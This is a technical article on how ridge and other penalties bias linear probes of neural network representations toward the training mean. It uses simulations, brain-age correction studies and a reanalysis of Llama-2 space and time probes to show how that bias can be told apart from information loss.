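# Regularisation bias in linear probes of neural network representations

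## How a penalty pulls a probe's predictions toward the training mean

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a chosen quantity, the target, from a neural network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. For instance, when a language model processes a person's name, one layer may produce a vector of 4,096 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products to estimate the person's year of birth. Researchers train the probe without changing the network.

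Most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes them more accurate on average, but it also pulls their predictions toward the mean of the training targets, and the pull is stronger for targets farther from that mean. Regularisation bias is the systematic part of a probe's error that comes from this penalty and not from the representation. Anyone who overlooks it may conclude that a network represents very early dates or very large numbers poorly, even when the activations encode them exactly.

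The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to 2015 work that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear classifier probe to compare the layers of a deep network, and found that a linear model could separate the classes more easily at each deeper layer.

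If a probe predicts well on examples outside its training data, a linear model can recover the target from the activations, but researchers often conclude more than that. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes a literature that treats successful decoding of places, dates and emotions as evidence that language models form internal models of the world. He objects that averaged static word vectors, with no network processing the text, predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures with a held-out R² of 0.42 to 0.59. Held-out R² is the share of the target's variance that a probe explains on data it did not see in training, calculated as one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the model may not use decodable information in its later computation.

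Both objections apply to probes that succeed, whereas regularisation bias matters when researchers treat a probe's errors as evidence of a gap or distortion in the network. That inference is safe only if the errors come from information loss, the part of the target's variation that no probe could recover from the activations.

### Why probes carry a penalty

Ordinary least squares (OLS) is linear regression with no penalty. It picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training examples. It works well when examples far outnumber inputs, but probes often have too few examples for this. The transformer activations in Barenholtz's comparison have 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, and Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *RAPTOR* that the dimension can match or exceed the number of labelled examples.

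With more inputs than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. With slightly fewer inputs than examples, the solution is unique but usually very unstable. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, illustrates this by fitting models of increasing size to 100 simulated examples. The test error of the unpenalised fits rose steeply as the number of parameters approached 100, then fell beyond 100, where he used the smallest weight vector that fits perfectly. The error of a well-tuned penalised fit stayed fairly flat throughout.

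The instability arises when the activations hardly vary along some direction. The data then contain little evidence about the weight there, and OLS fits whatever noise happens to line up with that direction. For a direction with variance σ², n examples and target noise of variance τ², the OLS weight has a sampling variance of τ²/(nσ²), which is very large when σ² is tiny.

(Researchers who use a probe's weights to edit activations face a further choice. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) uses OLS for that purpose and treats the penalised probe as a tool for prediction, whereas *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that unpenalised probes favour directions whose editing has little of the expected effect.)

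### The shrinkage factor

Ridge regression is the usual remedy. It adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the sum of squared errors, where the penalty strength λ is a number the researcher chooses. For activations xᵢ, targets yᵢ, weights w and an intercept b, ridge minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The penalty does not include the intercept b, so for any w the best intercept is b = ȳ − w·x̄, where the bars denote training means. Substituting this back removes b and leaves a regression of y − ȳ on x − x̄. This is why Hastie can centre the data first and then ignore the intercept.

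Next, rotate the centred activations onto their principal components: uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. And because the components are uncorrelated, the squared error splits into one term per component. If a is the OLS weight along a component with variance σ², and w is the ridge weight there, the part of the objective that depends on w is

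nσ²(w − a)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives nσ²(w − a) + λw = 0, and therefore

w = k·a, where k = σ²/(σ² + λ/n)

The shrinkage factor k is the fraction of the unpenalised weight that the penalty leaves along that component. It lies between 0 and 1 and is smallest where the activations vary least. Hastie writes k as d²/(d² + λ), where d² = nσ².

A prediction is the training mean ȳ plus the contribution of each component, and ridge multiplies each contribution by its own factor k. As λ grows, every k approaches zero, so the prediction approaches ȳ.

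A strong penalty pulls predictions toward the training mean only if the probe has an intercept or the targets are centred. Otherwise the prediction is w·x alone, which goes to zero as the weights do. For years of birth that average 1800, a very strong penalty then drives every prediction toward the year 0. Subtracting the mean from the targets before fitting prevents this, because zero then stands for the mean. Barenholtz's probes include a fitted intercept.

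### A case with no missing information

Suppose the activations determine the target exactly and linearly, with no noise, and suppose that k is 0.8 along every component that carries it. Then

ŷ − ȳ = 0.8 (y − ȳ)

and the error is 0.2 times the target's distance from the mean, always toward the mean. Take birth years with a mean of 1800 and a standard deviation of 100. The probe places someone born in 1780 at 1784, which nobody would notice. It places someone born in 1500, three standard deviations out, at 1560. That error of 0.6 standard deviations comes entirely from the penalty.

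The mean squared error in this case is 0.2² = 0.04 of the target's variance, so R² is still 0.96. The correlation between predictions and targets is exactly 1. Neither number gives any hint that the extreme predictions are off by decades. (A plot of predictions against targets would, and so would the response and calibration slopes, which the simulated probe of the next section puts to use.)

Real activations vary far more along some components than along others, so k is seldom the same for all of them. With λ/n still at 0.25, a component with variance 1 has k = 0.8, but a component with variance 0.01 has k = 0.04. If the target's variance is split equally between these two, R² drops to about 0.52, although the activations still determine the target completely. The drop in R² therefore depends on how the target's variance is split among the components as well as on λ.

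### What a given λ means

A reported λ says little on its own. Multiply all activations by a constant c and the variance of each component becomes c²σ². The shrinkage factor is then

k = c²σ²/(c²σ² + λ/n) = σ²/(σ² + (λ/c²)/n)

which is what the original activations would give with λ divided by c². With 1,000 examples, a component variance of 1 and λ = 250, k is 0.8. Make the activations ten times larger and the same λ gives k = 0.998; make them ten times smaller and k is 0.04. A researcher who applies one fixed λ to several layers, or to several models, may therefore penalise them very unequally.

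Standardising the activations so that each coordinate has unit variance removes this dependence on overall scale. Gao and colleagues standardise with training-set statistics so that a few high-variance coordinates do not dominate the tuning. But standardising rescales each coordinate by a different amount, which changes the principal components. *Deep Learning Partial Least Squares* (2021) notes more generally that ridge gives the same result when the inputs are rotated but not when they are rescaled.

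The shrinkage depends on sample size through λ/n. With λ fixed at 250, ten times as many examples raise k from 0.8 to 0.976. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of inputs, ridge and OLS become statistically indistinguishable as n grows if λ/n shrinks to zero fast enough. Some authors average the squared errors instead of summing them, so their λ corresponds to λ/n here. Gao and colleagues average the loss, and when they refit a probe on the training and validation data together, they multiply the chosen λ by the ratio of the old sample size to the new one. This keeps the penalty constant relative to the summed loss.

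### Other ways to regularise a probe

In *On the shrinkage behavior of partial least squares regression*, Krämer describes several methods, including ridge, by the factor they apply to each component of the OLS solution. The table gives these factors for four components with different variances. The ridge column uses λ/n = 0.25, the early-stopping column uses the matching training time, and truncation keeps the top two components. The partial least squares factors assume equal OLS weights on all four components and one step of the algorithm. All entries are calculated from the published formulas.

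| Variance of component | Ridge | Early-stopped gradient descent | Truncation | Partial least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.003 |

Truncation, or principal-component regression, keeps some components unchanged and drops the rest. The probe predicts only the mean for the part of the target that the dropped components carry, and it doesn't shrink the rest. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses probes of this kind, using components computed from separate unlabelled data. Dropping components loses signal, but keeping too many increases the variance, and error peaks sharply when the number of retained components equals the number of labelled examples. In the paper's model, the smallest representations did best when unlabelled data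 was plentiful and labels were few.

A probe trained for only a few epochs with λ = 0 may still pull its predictions toward the mean, because stopping early also shrinks the weights. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights learns high-variance directions first. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) show in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that, in the limit of small steps, the factor at time t is 1 − exp(−tσ²). If t equals the inverse of the ridge penalty (n/λ in the notation here), the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge. As the table shows, early stopping shrinks the high-variance components less than ridge does.

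The lasso penalises the sum of absolute weights. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, it subtracts the same amount from the size of every weight and sets any weight smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, a weight of 2 keeps 90% of its size, a weight of 0.5 keeps 60%, and a weight of 0.1 becomes zero. Unlike in ridge, the fraction kept depends on the size of the weight. The lasso also shrinks the weights on individual inputs rather than on principal components, so rotating the activations changes its predictions.

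Unlike the other methods, partial least squares builds its directions from the covariance between activations and targets, so its factors depend on the targets, and some exceed 1. After one step, each component's factor is its variance divided by a weighted average of all the variances, so the method expands the strongest components and shrinks the weak ones. In *The geometry of PLS shrinkages*, Foschi (2025) proves that the factor for the lowest-variance component is always below 1 and notes that factors can even be negative. A factor above 1 is a mistake when the factors are fixed, because it adds both bias and variance, but Krämer shows that this reasoning fails when the factors vary with the data. In her experiments, capping them at 1 usually helped, but only slightly.

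### Why cross-validation selects a biased probe

Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the probe at many candidate values on part of the training data, measure the error on the part left out, and keep the value with the lowest average error. Barenholtz, for example, searched 29 values between 0.01 and 100,000 for his transformer probes. This procedure can select a λ that pushes extreme predictions off target, because it minimises total error, and a penalty that adds bias also reduces variance.

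For a single component, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is

σ²a²(1 − k)² + k²τ²/n

where a now stands for the true weight and the activations count as fixed. The expression to the left of the plus sign is squared bias, the one to the right variance. At k = 1 there is no bias. Lower k slightly and the bias grows with the square of the change, while the variance falls in direct proportion to it. So a little shrinkage always reduces the expected error when there is any noise.

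Suppose a probe is trained on 200 examples with 50 components of equal variance. Each component explains 1% of the target's variance, and the remaining half is noise. Measured as a fraction of the target's variance, OLS adds an estimation error of 0.125 to the noise. Ridge with k = 0.8 adds 0.02 of squared bias and 0.08 of variance, and their sum of 0.10 is the lowest total for any k. The penalty that minimises average error therefore shrinks the recoverable signal by a fifth at every distance from the mean.

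Rare targets have little effect on the λ that cross-validation chooses. If the targets follow a normal distribution, only 0.27% lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Their errors are large, but they contribute only about 3% of the total squared bias. Cross-validation could remove that 3% only by weakening the penalty for every example, which would increase variance everywhere. In the noise-free case above, the penalty has no variance to reduce, so cross-validation with enough examples would choose the smallest candidate λ. A k of 0.8 in that case would mean that someone had fixed λ in advance.

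Gao and colleagues compared a tuned λ with a fixed one for two-class probes across six models and six datasets. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, averaged over layers, and usually made the direction of the weights more stable when the researchers dropped a fifth of the training data.

Shrinkage does not always help. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) cites results in which the best λ can be negative when there are far more inputs than examples and the target is aligned with the strongest components. These results do not contradict the argument above, which starts from unbiased weights, because no such starting point exists when there are more inputs than examples. As Hastie notes, the fit cannot reach any part of the true weight vector outside the directions that the training examples span, so even a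 vanishing penalty leaves bias.

A more common problem is that ridge uses the same λ for every component. The factor that minimises the error for a component is σ²a²/(σ²a² + τ²/n), which depends on how much of the target the component carries. Ridge applies this factor to every component only if all the true weights have the same square, τ²/λ. When a low-variance component carries much of the target, ridge shrinks it too much. *Local shrinkage rules, Levy processes, and regularized regression* (2010) found signs of this for both ridge and truncation on three datasets. In one, a simulation with known weights, the most important component ranked twelfth by variance.

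The condition of equal weights has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance ω². The posterior mean of the weights, which is their average given the training data, is then exactly the ridge solution with λ = τ²/ω². This penalty is larger when the targets are noisier or the prior belief in small weights is stronger. Ali and colleagues show that this λ minimises ridge's average error over weight vectors drawn from the prior.

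If the prior is right, the true targets of examples that receive the same prediction average out to that prediction, so in this sense the probe is unbiased. But someone who asks how a network represents people born in 1500 is selecting examples by their true target, and the predictions for those people are still, on average, too close to the training mean.

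## A simulated probe whose information content is known

A probe may predict a birth year too close to the average for someone born in 1500 because the penalty shrank its weights, because the activations lack some of the information about birth year, or because they encode the year along a curve that no straight line fits. We don't know in advance which cause applies in a real network, but we choose the cause in a simulation, so we can see how similar the three can look and which tests distinguish them.

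Measure the target y in standard deviations from its mean, and suppose that it follows a normal distribution. Split it into two independent parts:

y = m + e

Here m is a linear function of the activations, and e is independent of them. If m has variance r² and e has variance 1 − r², then r² is the population R², the highest R² that any probe could reach with unlimited data, and 1 − r² is the information loss. Suppose also that there are enough training examples to make sampling error in the weights negligible, so that an unpenalised probe predicts m. A penalty that shrinks every component by the same factor k then gives

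ŷ = k·m

### The response slope and the calibration slope

A regression slope is the covariance of two variables divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. Because m is independent of e, its covariance with y is its own variance, r², and the covariance of ŷ with y is k·r². The response slope comes from regressing predictions on true targets, so it divides this covariance by the variance of y, which is 1. The calibration slope comes from regressing true targets on held-out predictions, so it divides by the variance of ŷ, which is k²r²:

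response slope = k·r²

calibration slope = k·r²/(k²r²) = 1/k

Information loss and the penalty both lower the response slope, but only the penalty changes the calibration slope. With no penalty, the response slope is r², so even an ideal probe compresses its predictions toward the mean unless the activations completely determine the target. This is because part of an extreme target's distance from the mean usually comes from e, which is absent from the activations. *Statistical Pitfalls in Brain Age Analyses* (Butler, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes this regression toward the mean as a useful feature of prediction rather than a failure.

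In the curved encoding, one activation holds the target's percentile as a number between 0 and 1, without noise, so it determines the target exactly. But the best straight line predicts 3.39 times the percentile's distance from 0.5, so no prediction is more than 1.69 standard deviations from the mean. The table compares this probe with three others.

| Cause of error | R² | Response slope | Calibration slope | Average prediction at y = 3 |
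|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone (r² = 1, k = 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.40 |
| Information loss alone (r² = 0.8, k = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| Penalty and information loss (r² = 0.8, k = 0.9) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.11 | 2.16 |
| Curved encoding alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.69 |

For birth years with the same mean and spread as before, the over-penalised probe with complete information and the unpenalised probe that lacks a fifth of the variance both place people born in 1500 at 1560, on average. Only the calibration slope and R² differ. The curved encoding is harder to notice, because both slopes and R² look excellent even though the probe places the same people at 1631. A single slope mostly reflects the middle of the distribution, but a plot of true targets against predictions would bend sharply at both ends.

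### Error at different distances from the mean

Among examples with the same true target y, the ideal prediction m has mean r²y and variance r²(1 − r²). The penalised prediction therefore has mean k·r²y and variance k²r²(1 − r²), and its expected squared error is

(1 − k·r²)²y² + k²r²(1 − r²)

The term with y² is the squared average miss, which grows with distance from the mean. The remaining term is the scatter of predictions around their average, which is the same everywhere. Lowering k increases the miss and reduces the scatter. For r² = 0.8 the formula gives these errors:

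| True target | k = 1 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Average over all targets | 0.200 | 0.208 |

The penalty raises the average error by only 4%, but it raises the error for targets three standard deviations from the mean by about 60%. It lowers the error for every target within 0.89 standard deviations of the mean, which covers about 63% of examples. A researcher who compares these probes by average error would see little difference between them.

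The k = 1 column also shows that larger errors at the extremes are not evidence of a penalty, since the ideal probe has them too. With k = 0.9, the average prediction for people born in 1500 is 1584, which is 84 years too late. Information loss accounts for 60 of those years and the penalty for the other 24.

### When rescaling fails

If the penalty shrinks every component equally, multiplying the centred predictions by the calibration slope undoes the damage. With unequal shrinkage this no longer works. Take two components with variances 1 and 0.01, let each carry half of the target's variance with nothing missing, and set λ/n to 0.1. The shrinkage factors are then 0.91 and 0.09, and

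R² = 1 − ½(0.09² + 0.91²) = 0.58

The calibration slope is 1.20. Multiplying all predictions by 1.20 raises R² to only 0.60, because the weak component must be scaled by 11 and the strong one by 1.1. OLS with ample data recovers both weights and reaches an R² of 1.

After the rescaling, the calibration slope is exactly 1. Predictions and targets now have the same joint distribution as those of an ideal probe on a representation with r² = 0.60, so no statistic calculated from them alone can distinguish whether the probe suppressed 40% of the variance or the network never encoded it. A researcher needs the activations to determine which is the case.

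### Tests that use only the predictions

The held-out calibration slope is the easiest test to run. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) describes Copas's 1983 version as the factor by which fitted coefficients must shrink to predict new cases without systematic error. A slope well above 1 is good evidence of too much shrinkage.

A calibration slope of 1 is much weaker evidence that there is no shrinkage. The formula 1/k assumed exact weights, but real weights contain sampling noise, which makes predictions vary too much and lowers the slope. In the earlier example with 200 examples and 50 equal components, half of the target's variance is noise. OLS predictions have a variance of 0.625, of which only 0.5 is signal, so the slope is 0.8. Ridge with the best k, also 0.8, raises it to exactly 1. A slope of 1 means that no rescaling would reduce the average error, and with equal components,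 choosing the best λ also sets the best scale. A well-tuned probe can therefore have a slope of exactly 1 while shrinking the recoverable signal by a fifth.

The calibration slope also depends on the spread of the test targets. Suppose a researcher builds a test set with extra early and late birth years, so that its standard deviation is twice that of the training set. An ideal unpenalised probe with r² = 0.8 then has a calibration slope of 1.18 and looks over-shrunk. On a test set with half the training spread, the same probe has a slope of 0.63 and looks badly overfitted. The response slope is 0.8 in both cases. A test set used to measure the calibration slope should therefore have the same distribution of targets as the training set.

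Rank correlation measures how well the predictions put the examples in the right order. Uniform shrinkage doesn't change the order, so the probe with k = 0.8 and full information has a rank correlation of 1. With information loss alone and r² = 0.8, it is 0.89. A near-perfect rank correlation combined with a low response slope is therefore evidence against information loss. But it doesn't show that the penalty is the cause, because the percentile encoding also gives a rank correlation of 1. A low rank correlation doesn't prove that information is missing, either. In the two-component example, the penalty distorts the balance between the components, which changes the order of the predictions and lowers the rank correlation to 0.76.

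### Tests that refit the probe

A sweep over λ refits the probe at many penalty strengths. If predictions for extreme targets move outward as λ falls, and held-out error does not rise, the penalty was shrinking them. In the two-component example, lowering λ/n from 0.1 to 0.01 raises R² from 0.58 to 0.87, and lowering λ/n to 0.001 raises R² to 0.996. Recording the response slope and the error at extreme targets at each λ, along with R², is useful because R² can stay nearly flat while the other two change.

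With limited data, a sweep over λ can suggest the wrong conclusion. Hastie simulated 100 examples with 54 inputs and a population R² of 0.77. The OLS coefficients were unbiased but varied widely, and the lowest prediction error came at a positive λ. Error rose below that λ because 100 examples were too few to estimate the remaining signal, but someone might take the rise to mean that the representation held nothing more.

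An OLS refit with many more samples than dimensions avoids this problem. Any compression that survives it comes from information loss or a curved encoding. The question is how many samples are enough, and Tipton gives a formula for the expected R² when OLS predicts each example from a fit to all the others. For n examples and p inputs, it is approximately

r² − (1 − r²)(p + 1)/((n − p − 1)D\*)

apart from a small correction that vanishes as n grows. D\* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how evenly the examples share influence over the fit; 1 means perfectly evenly. For Hastie's simulation with D\* = 1, the full formula gives an expected R² of about 0.48, far below the 0.77 that the inputs contain.

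For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and r² = 0.8, again with D\* = 1, the expected R² of OLS with 5,000 examples is −0.11, which is worse than predicting the mean for every example. An OLS refit on a few thousand examples is therefore very weak evidence of what a layer of this size encodes. The expected R² rises to 0.66 with 10,000 examples, 0.75 with 20,000 and 0.79 with 100,000. Coming within 0.01 of the true value takes about 86,000 examples, or 21 per dimension. In Tipton's test designs with 100 observations and 10 inputs, skewed inputs reduced D\* to 0.75 on average, which would raise the requirement here to roughly 113,000.

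When that many examples are not available, the researcher can instead plot a learning curve by fitting the probe on increasing amounts of data and checking whether the held-out score is still rising. If it is, the current score understates the information in the activations.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. If the software averages the squared errors, a fixed penalty setting keeps λ/n constant, and in the two-component example R² stays at 0.58 however much data the researcher adds. If λ itself is fixed, the penalty's effect shrinks as n grows, but sometimes very slowly. For example, if the weak component's variance is 0.0001 instead of 0.01 and λ is 100, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples raises R² only from 0.50 to 0.51, which looks like a ceiling, but with a million examples it reaches 0.87. Choosing λ again at each sample size makes the curve more informative, although a weak component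 may still need more data than the curve covers.

### A nonlinear probe and a planted target

A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network trained on the activations, can test for a curved encoding. With the percentile encoding, it could recover targets that every linear probe misses, even OLS with unlimited data. Comparing it with a linear probe is fair only if the linear probe is not over-shrunk. In the two-component example, the encoding is perfectly linear, yet a nonlinear probe that shrinks the weak component less would easily beat the linear probe's 0.58. A researcher could mistake that gain for evidence of curvature.

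A nonlinear probe may also fail to improve on the linear one, even though the encoding is curved. It has few extreme examples from which to learn the curve's shape at the ends, and its own penalty or early stopping may flatten them. Noise makes this worse because the percentile rises by 0.19 between y = 0 and y = 0.5, but by only 0.001 between y = 3 and y = 3.5. Noise that barely matters in the middle therefore erases the differences among extreme targets, and no probe can recover the lost information.

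A planted target is an exact linear function of the activations, such as v·x for weights v chosen by the researcher. The researcher fits the probe to it with the same examples and the same λ as for the real target. Because the activations fully determine the planted target and the relationship is linear, any compression must come from the penalty or from having too few examples. Adding noise to the planted target makes the test more like the real task.

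The result depends heavily on v. If v gives both components of the example the same weight, the strong component carries 99% of the planted target's variance, because its variance is 100 times larger. The probe then reaches an R² of 0.98 on the planted target but only 0.58 on the real one, to which the two components contribute equally. Using the penalised probe's own predictions as the planted target also gives 0.98, since the penalty has already removed most of the weak component from them. It is better to plant a separate target along each of many components, including weak ones. This measures the shrinkage along each component, although it cannot show which components carry the real target.

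### Negative penalties

If ridge shrinks a probe's weights too much, one possible remedy is a negative penalty. With negative λ, the shrinkage factor σ²/(σ² + λ/n) exceeds 1, so ridge expands the OLS weights. Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, study this as a correction for small-data regression in which much of the signal lies along low-variance directions.

They prove that the method has a unique solution only if λ/n stays above minus the smallest variance of any component in the training data. As λ/n approaches that limit, the factor for the weakest component grows without bound. When a probe has more dimensions than examples, the smallest variance is zero, so λ cannot be negative unless the researcher first restricts the fit to the directions that the examples span.

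Within the allowed range, the expansion is strongest for the components that ordinary ridge shrinks most. In the two-component example, OLS is already correct, so any expansion overshoots. With λ/n = −0.005, the strong component's factor is 1.005 and the weak one's is 2. R² falls to 0.50, and the average prediction for a target of 3 is 4.5.

Kim and Oh offer limited evidence for using a negative penalty. Their central theorem shows when reducing an estimator's existing positive penalty lowers the expected error, but the reduction it guarantees is smaller than the original penalty, so the total remains positive. Their error formula implies that the best total penalty is positive whenever there is any noise. In one of their simulations, where the smallest component variance was 0.021, the test error was 0.148 at a penalty of 0.05, 0.150 at zero and 0.152 at −0.0053. It rose to 0.477 at −0.018,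 close to the limit. For most over-shrunk probes, a smaller positive λ is the simpler correction. A negative λ could make sense where another step, such as early stopping, has already shrunk the weights.

### Brain age and corrections that use the answer

A researcher can correct the bias in a model's predictions afterwards instead of refitting the model. Neuroscientists have tried this with models that predict a person's age from a brain scan. They call the prediction brain age and interpret its difference from true age, the brain-age gap, as a sign that a brain is ageing quickly or slowly. The models overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people, so the gap depends on age even in healthy brains.

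Published corrections begin by regressing predicted age on true age, which gives a slope α (the response slope) and an intercept β. Beheshti, Nugent and colleagues (2019), in *Bias-adjustment in neuroimaging-based brain age frameworks*, compare a method by Cole and colleagues with their own. Cole's method inverts the line:

corrected age = (predicted age − β)/α

Beheshti and colleagues instead regress the gap on true age and subtract the fitted value from the prediction. de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, write the same adjustment as

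corrected age = predicted age + true age − (α × true age + β)

Cole's formula needs only the prediction and the two coefficients. The other one needs the person's true age, which is the quantity that the model was supposed to predict. (A further variant, used in *A multimodal ensemble stacking model improves brain age prediction and reveals associations*, adjusts the gap with its mean and standard deviation among people of the same true age, and so needs the true age as well.)

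The probe with r² = 0.8 and k = 0.9 shows how each adjustment affects the squared error. The table includes ordinary recalibration, which multiplies centred predictions by the calibration slope.

| Adjustment | Average | At y = 0 | At y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| Multiply by the calibration slope | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Divide by the response slope | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
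| Subtract an offset based on the true target | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Dividing by the response slope makes the predictions right on average at every target, but it magnifies their scatter, so the average error goes up. The true-target offset appears to reduce the error everywhere, even below 0.20, the minimum that information loss allows for a probe that does not use the true target. This happens because each corrected prediction equals the true target plus the original prediction's deviation from the trend. A stronger penalty shrinks these deviations, so the corrected predictions look better. As λ grows without limit, they approach the true targets, even though every original prediction approaches the mean.

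Butler and colleagues derived the resulting inflation. If r is the correlation between predicted and true age, and v is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of true age, the correlation after correction is

1/√(1 + v(1 − r²))

when the correction line comes from the test data. For an OLS model evaluated on the data it was fitted to, v equals r², and the corrected correlation is never below 0.894, the value at r² = 0.5. (The paper prints a minimum of 0.9177, which is the value at r = 0.5, and *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs* repeats it.) A model that has learned nothing predicts the mean age for everyone, so v is zero and its corrected correlation is 1. Among the published results that Butler and colleagues list, one correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.99.

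Beheshti and colleagues had presented such an increase as an improvement. On 75 healthy people held out of training, the uncorrected predictions had a squared correlation with true age of 0.24 and a mean absolute error of 4.71 years. Cole's method left the squared correlation at 0.24 and raised the error to 9.02 years. Their own method gave 0.81 and 2.66 years, and they concluded that it was more accurate. But the formula predicts such a jump without any gain in information. In their training data, the gap fell by about 0.7 years per year of age, so the response slope was about 0.3, and the squared correlation was 0.38. From the slope and this correlation, the formula gives a corrected squared correlation of 0.87, and they reported 0.88.

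To check how corrected metrics respond to a bad model, de Lange and colleagues randomly reassigned up to 75% of the ages in two datasets, of 37,156 and 622 people, and retrained their models. The corrected metrics indicated high accuracy even for models that had performed poorly, so the researchers recommend inspecting the uncorrected results.

The corrections are legitimate for comparing groups. In the study by Beheshti and colleagues, the mean gaps before correction were 0.20 years for healthy people, 0.13 for people with mild cognitive impairment and 0.61 for people with Alzheimer's disease, with no significant difference. Their correction raised the Alzheimer's group's mean gap to 4.09 years and Cole's raised it to 13.87, but the standardised difference from the healthy group was 1.19 with both. *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE* recommends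 the simpler method of including true age as a covariate. A researcher could likewise ask whether a probe dates politicians later than scientists born in the same year, and control for the true year. That comparison would be sound, but it would be wrong to report the probe's accuracy using the corrected dates.

Butler and colleagues doubt that even the corrected gap measures brain development. They trained a model on 317 young people without a history of mental illness and applied it to 862 with such a history. The correction raised the correlation between predicted and true age from 0.773 to 0.884. The raw gap correlated with performance on complex reasoning tasks at −0.30, but the corrected gap at only −0.01. They conclude that age had produced the association.

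Corrected scores also depend on which sample the correction line is fitted to. In *MRI‐informed cortical features for brain age prediction in age‐specific adulthoods*, the uncorrected R² for people aged 18 to 38 was 0.16. A line fitted to the training sample lowered it to −0.35, whereas a line fitted to the test sample raised it to 0.77.

The criticism has only partly changed practice. *Deviation in development of dorsal association tracts during preadolescence links to concurrent* corrects its gap measure but reports accuracy only for the uncorrected predictions. *The brain age gap as a predictor of alcohol initiation in adolescence* reports the error both before and after correction. It fell from 2.28 to 1.43 years, although the raw predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with age. *Mapping the brain-web morphology to characterise ageing and cognitive impairment* compared three corrections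 and adopted the one based on true age because it had the lowest error. That formula puts the true age into the prediction, so the comparison favoured it.

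## Places and dates in Llama-2

For a real network, we have to infer from the reported scores how much of the target the activations carry. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports enough scores to do this. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether Llama-2, a family of language models Meta released in 2023, had learned a map of the world and a timeline of history from predicting text.

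They assembled six datasets of names, each name paired with a location or date, and ran every name through the models. At each layer they recorded the residual stream, the activation vector to which each layer adds its output, at the name's last token (a word or a piece of one). They then fitted ridge probes to the coordinates or dates and chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a probe on each training example after fitting it to all the others. The table gives the held-out R² at 60% of the models' depth. 7B and 70B stand for 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the nonlinear probe is a neural network with 256 hidden units.

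| Dataset | Names | Linear, 7B | Linear, 70B | Nonlinear, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

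R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the location or date in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably. For headlines, the probe did better on a full stop added after the headline than on the headline's last word.

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights resembled the probe's. One neuron in the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. Fixing its activation at different values changed the model's prediction of when a famous song, film or book was written. They concluded that the models represent space and time linearly and have some basic ingredients of a world model.

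The ridge formula in the paper has no intercept, and Gurnee and Tegmark don't mention centring, the candidate values of λ, or whether latitude and longitude share one λ. Without an intercept or centring, the penalty also shrinks the constant part of the target. Every longitude in New York is close to −74 degrees, so shrinking that constant by 0.1% would move every prediction about 6 km east.

These details seem to matter little for two of the other datasets. Barenholtz refitted the 7B probes with an intercept and his own range of λ, and obtained an R² of 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for years of death, almost the same as the published scores.

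### What the scores imply about compression

When the calibration slope is 1, the response slope equals R². A calibrated probe with an R² of 0.359 therefore has a response slope of about 0.36, and a place 10 km north of the average New York location appears, on average, 3.6 km north of it. The resulting map looks badly squashed, but the squashing alone is not a sign of too strong a penalty. (The published R² averages the two coordinates, so the slopes for latitude and longitude may differ.)

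Over-regularisation could produce the same R². If the activations determined the coordinates exactly and the penalty shrank every component by the same factor k, an R² of 0.36 would require k = 0.2, because 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The calibration slope would then be 5 instead of 1. Cross-validation would be unlikely to choose such a λ, but the paper reports no calibration slopes that would rule it out.

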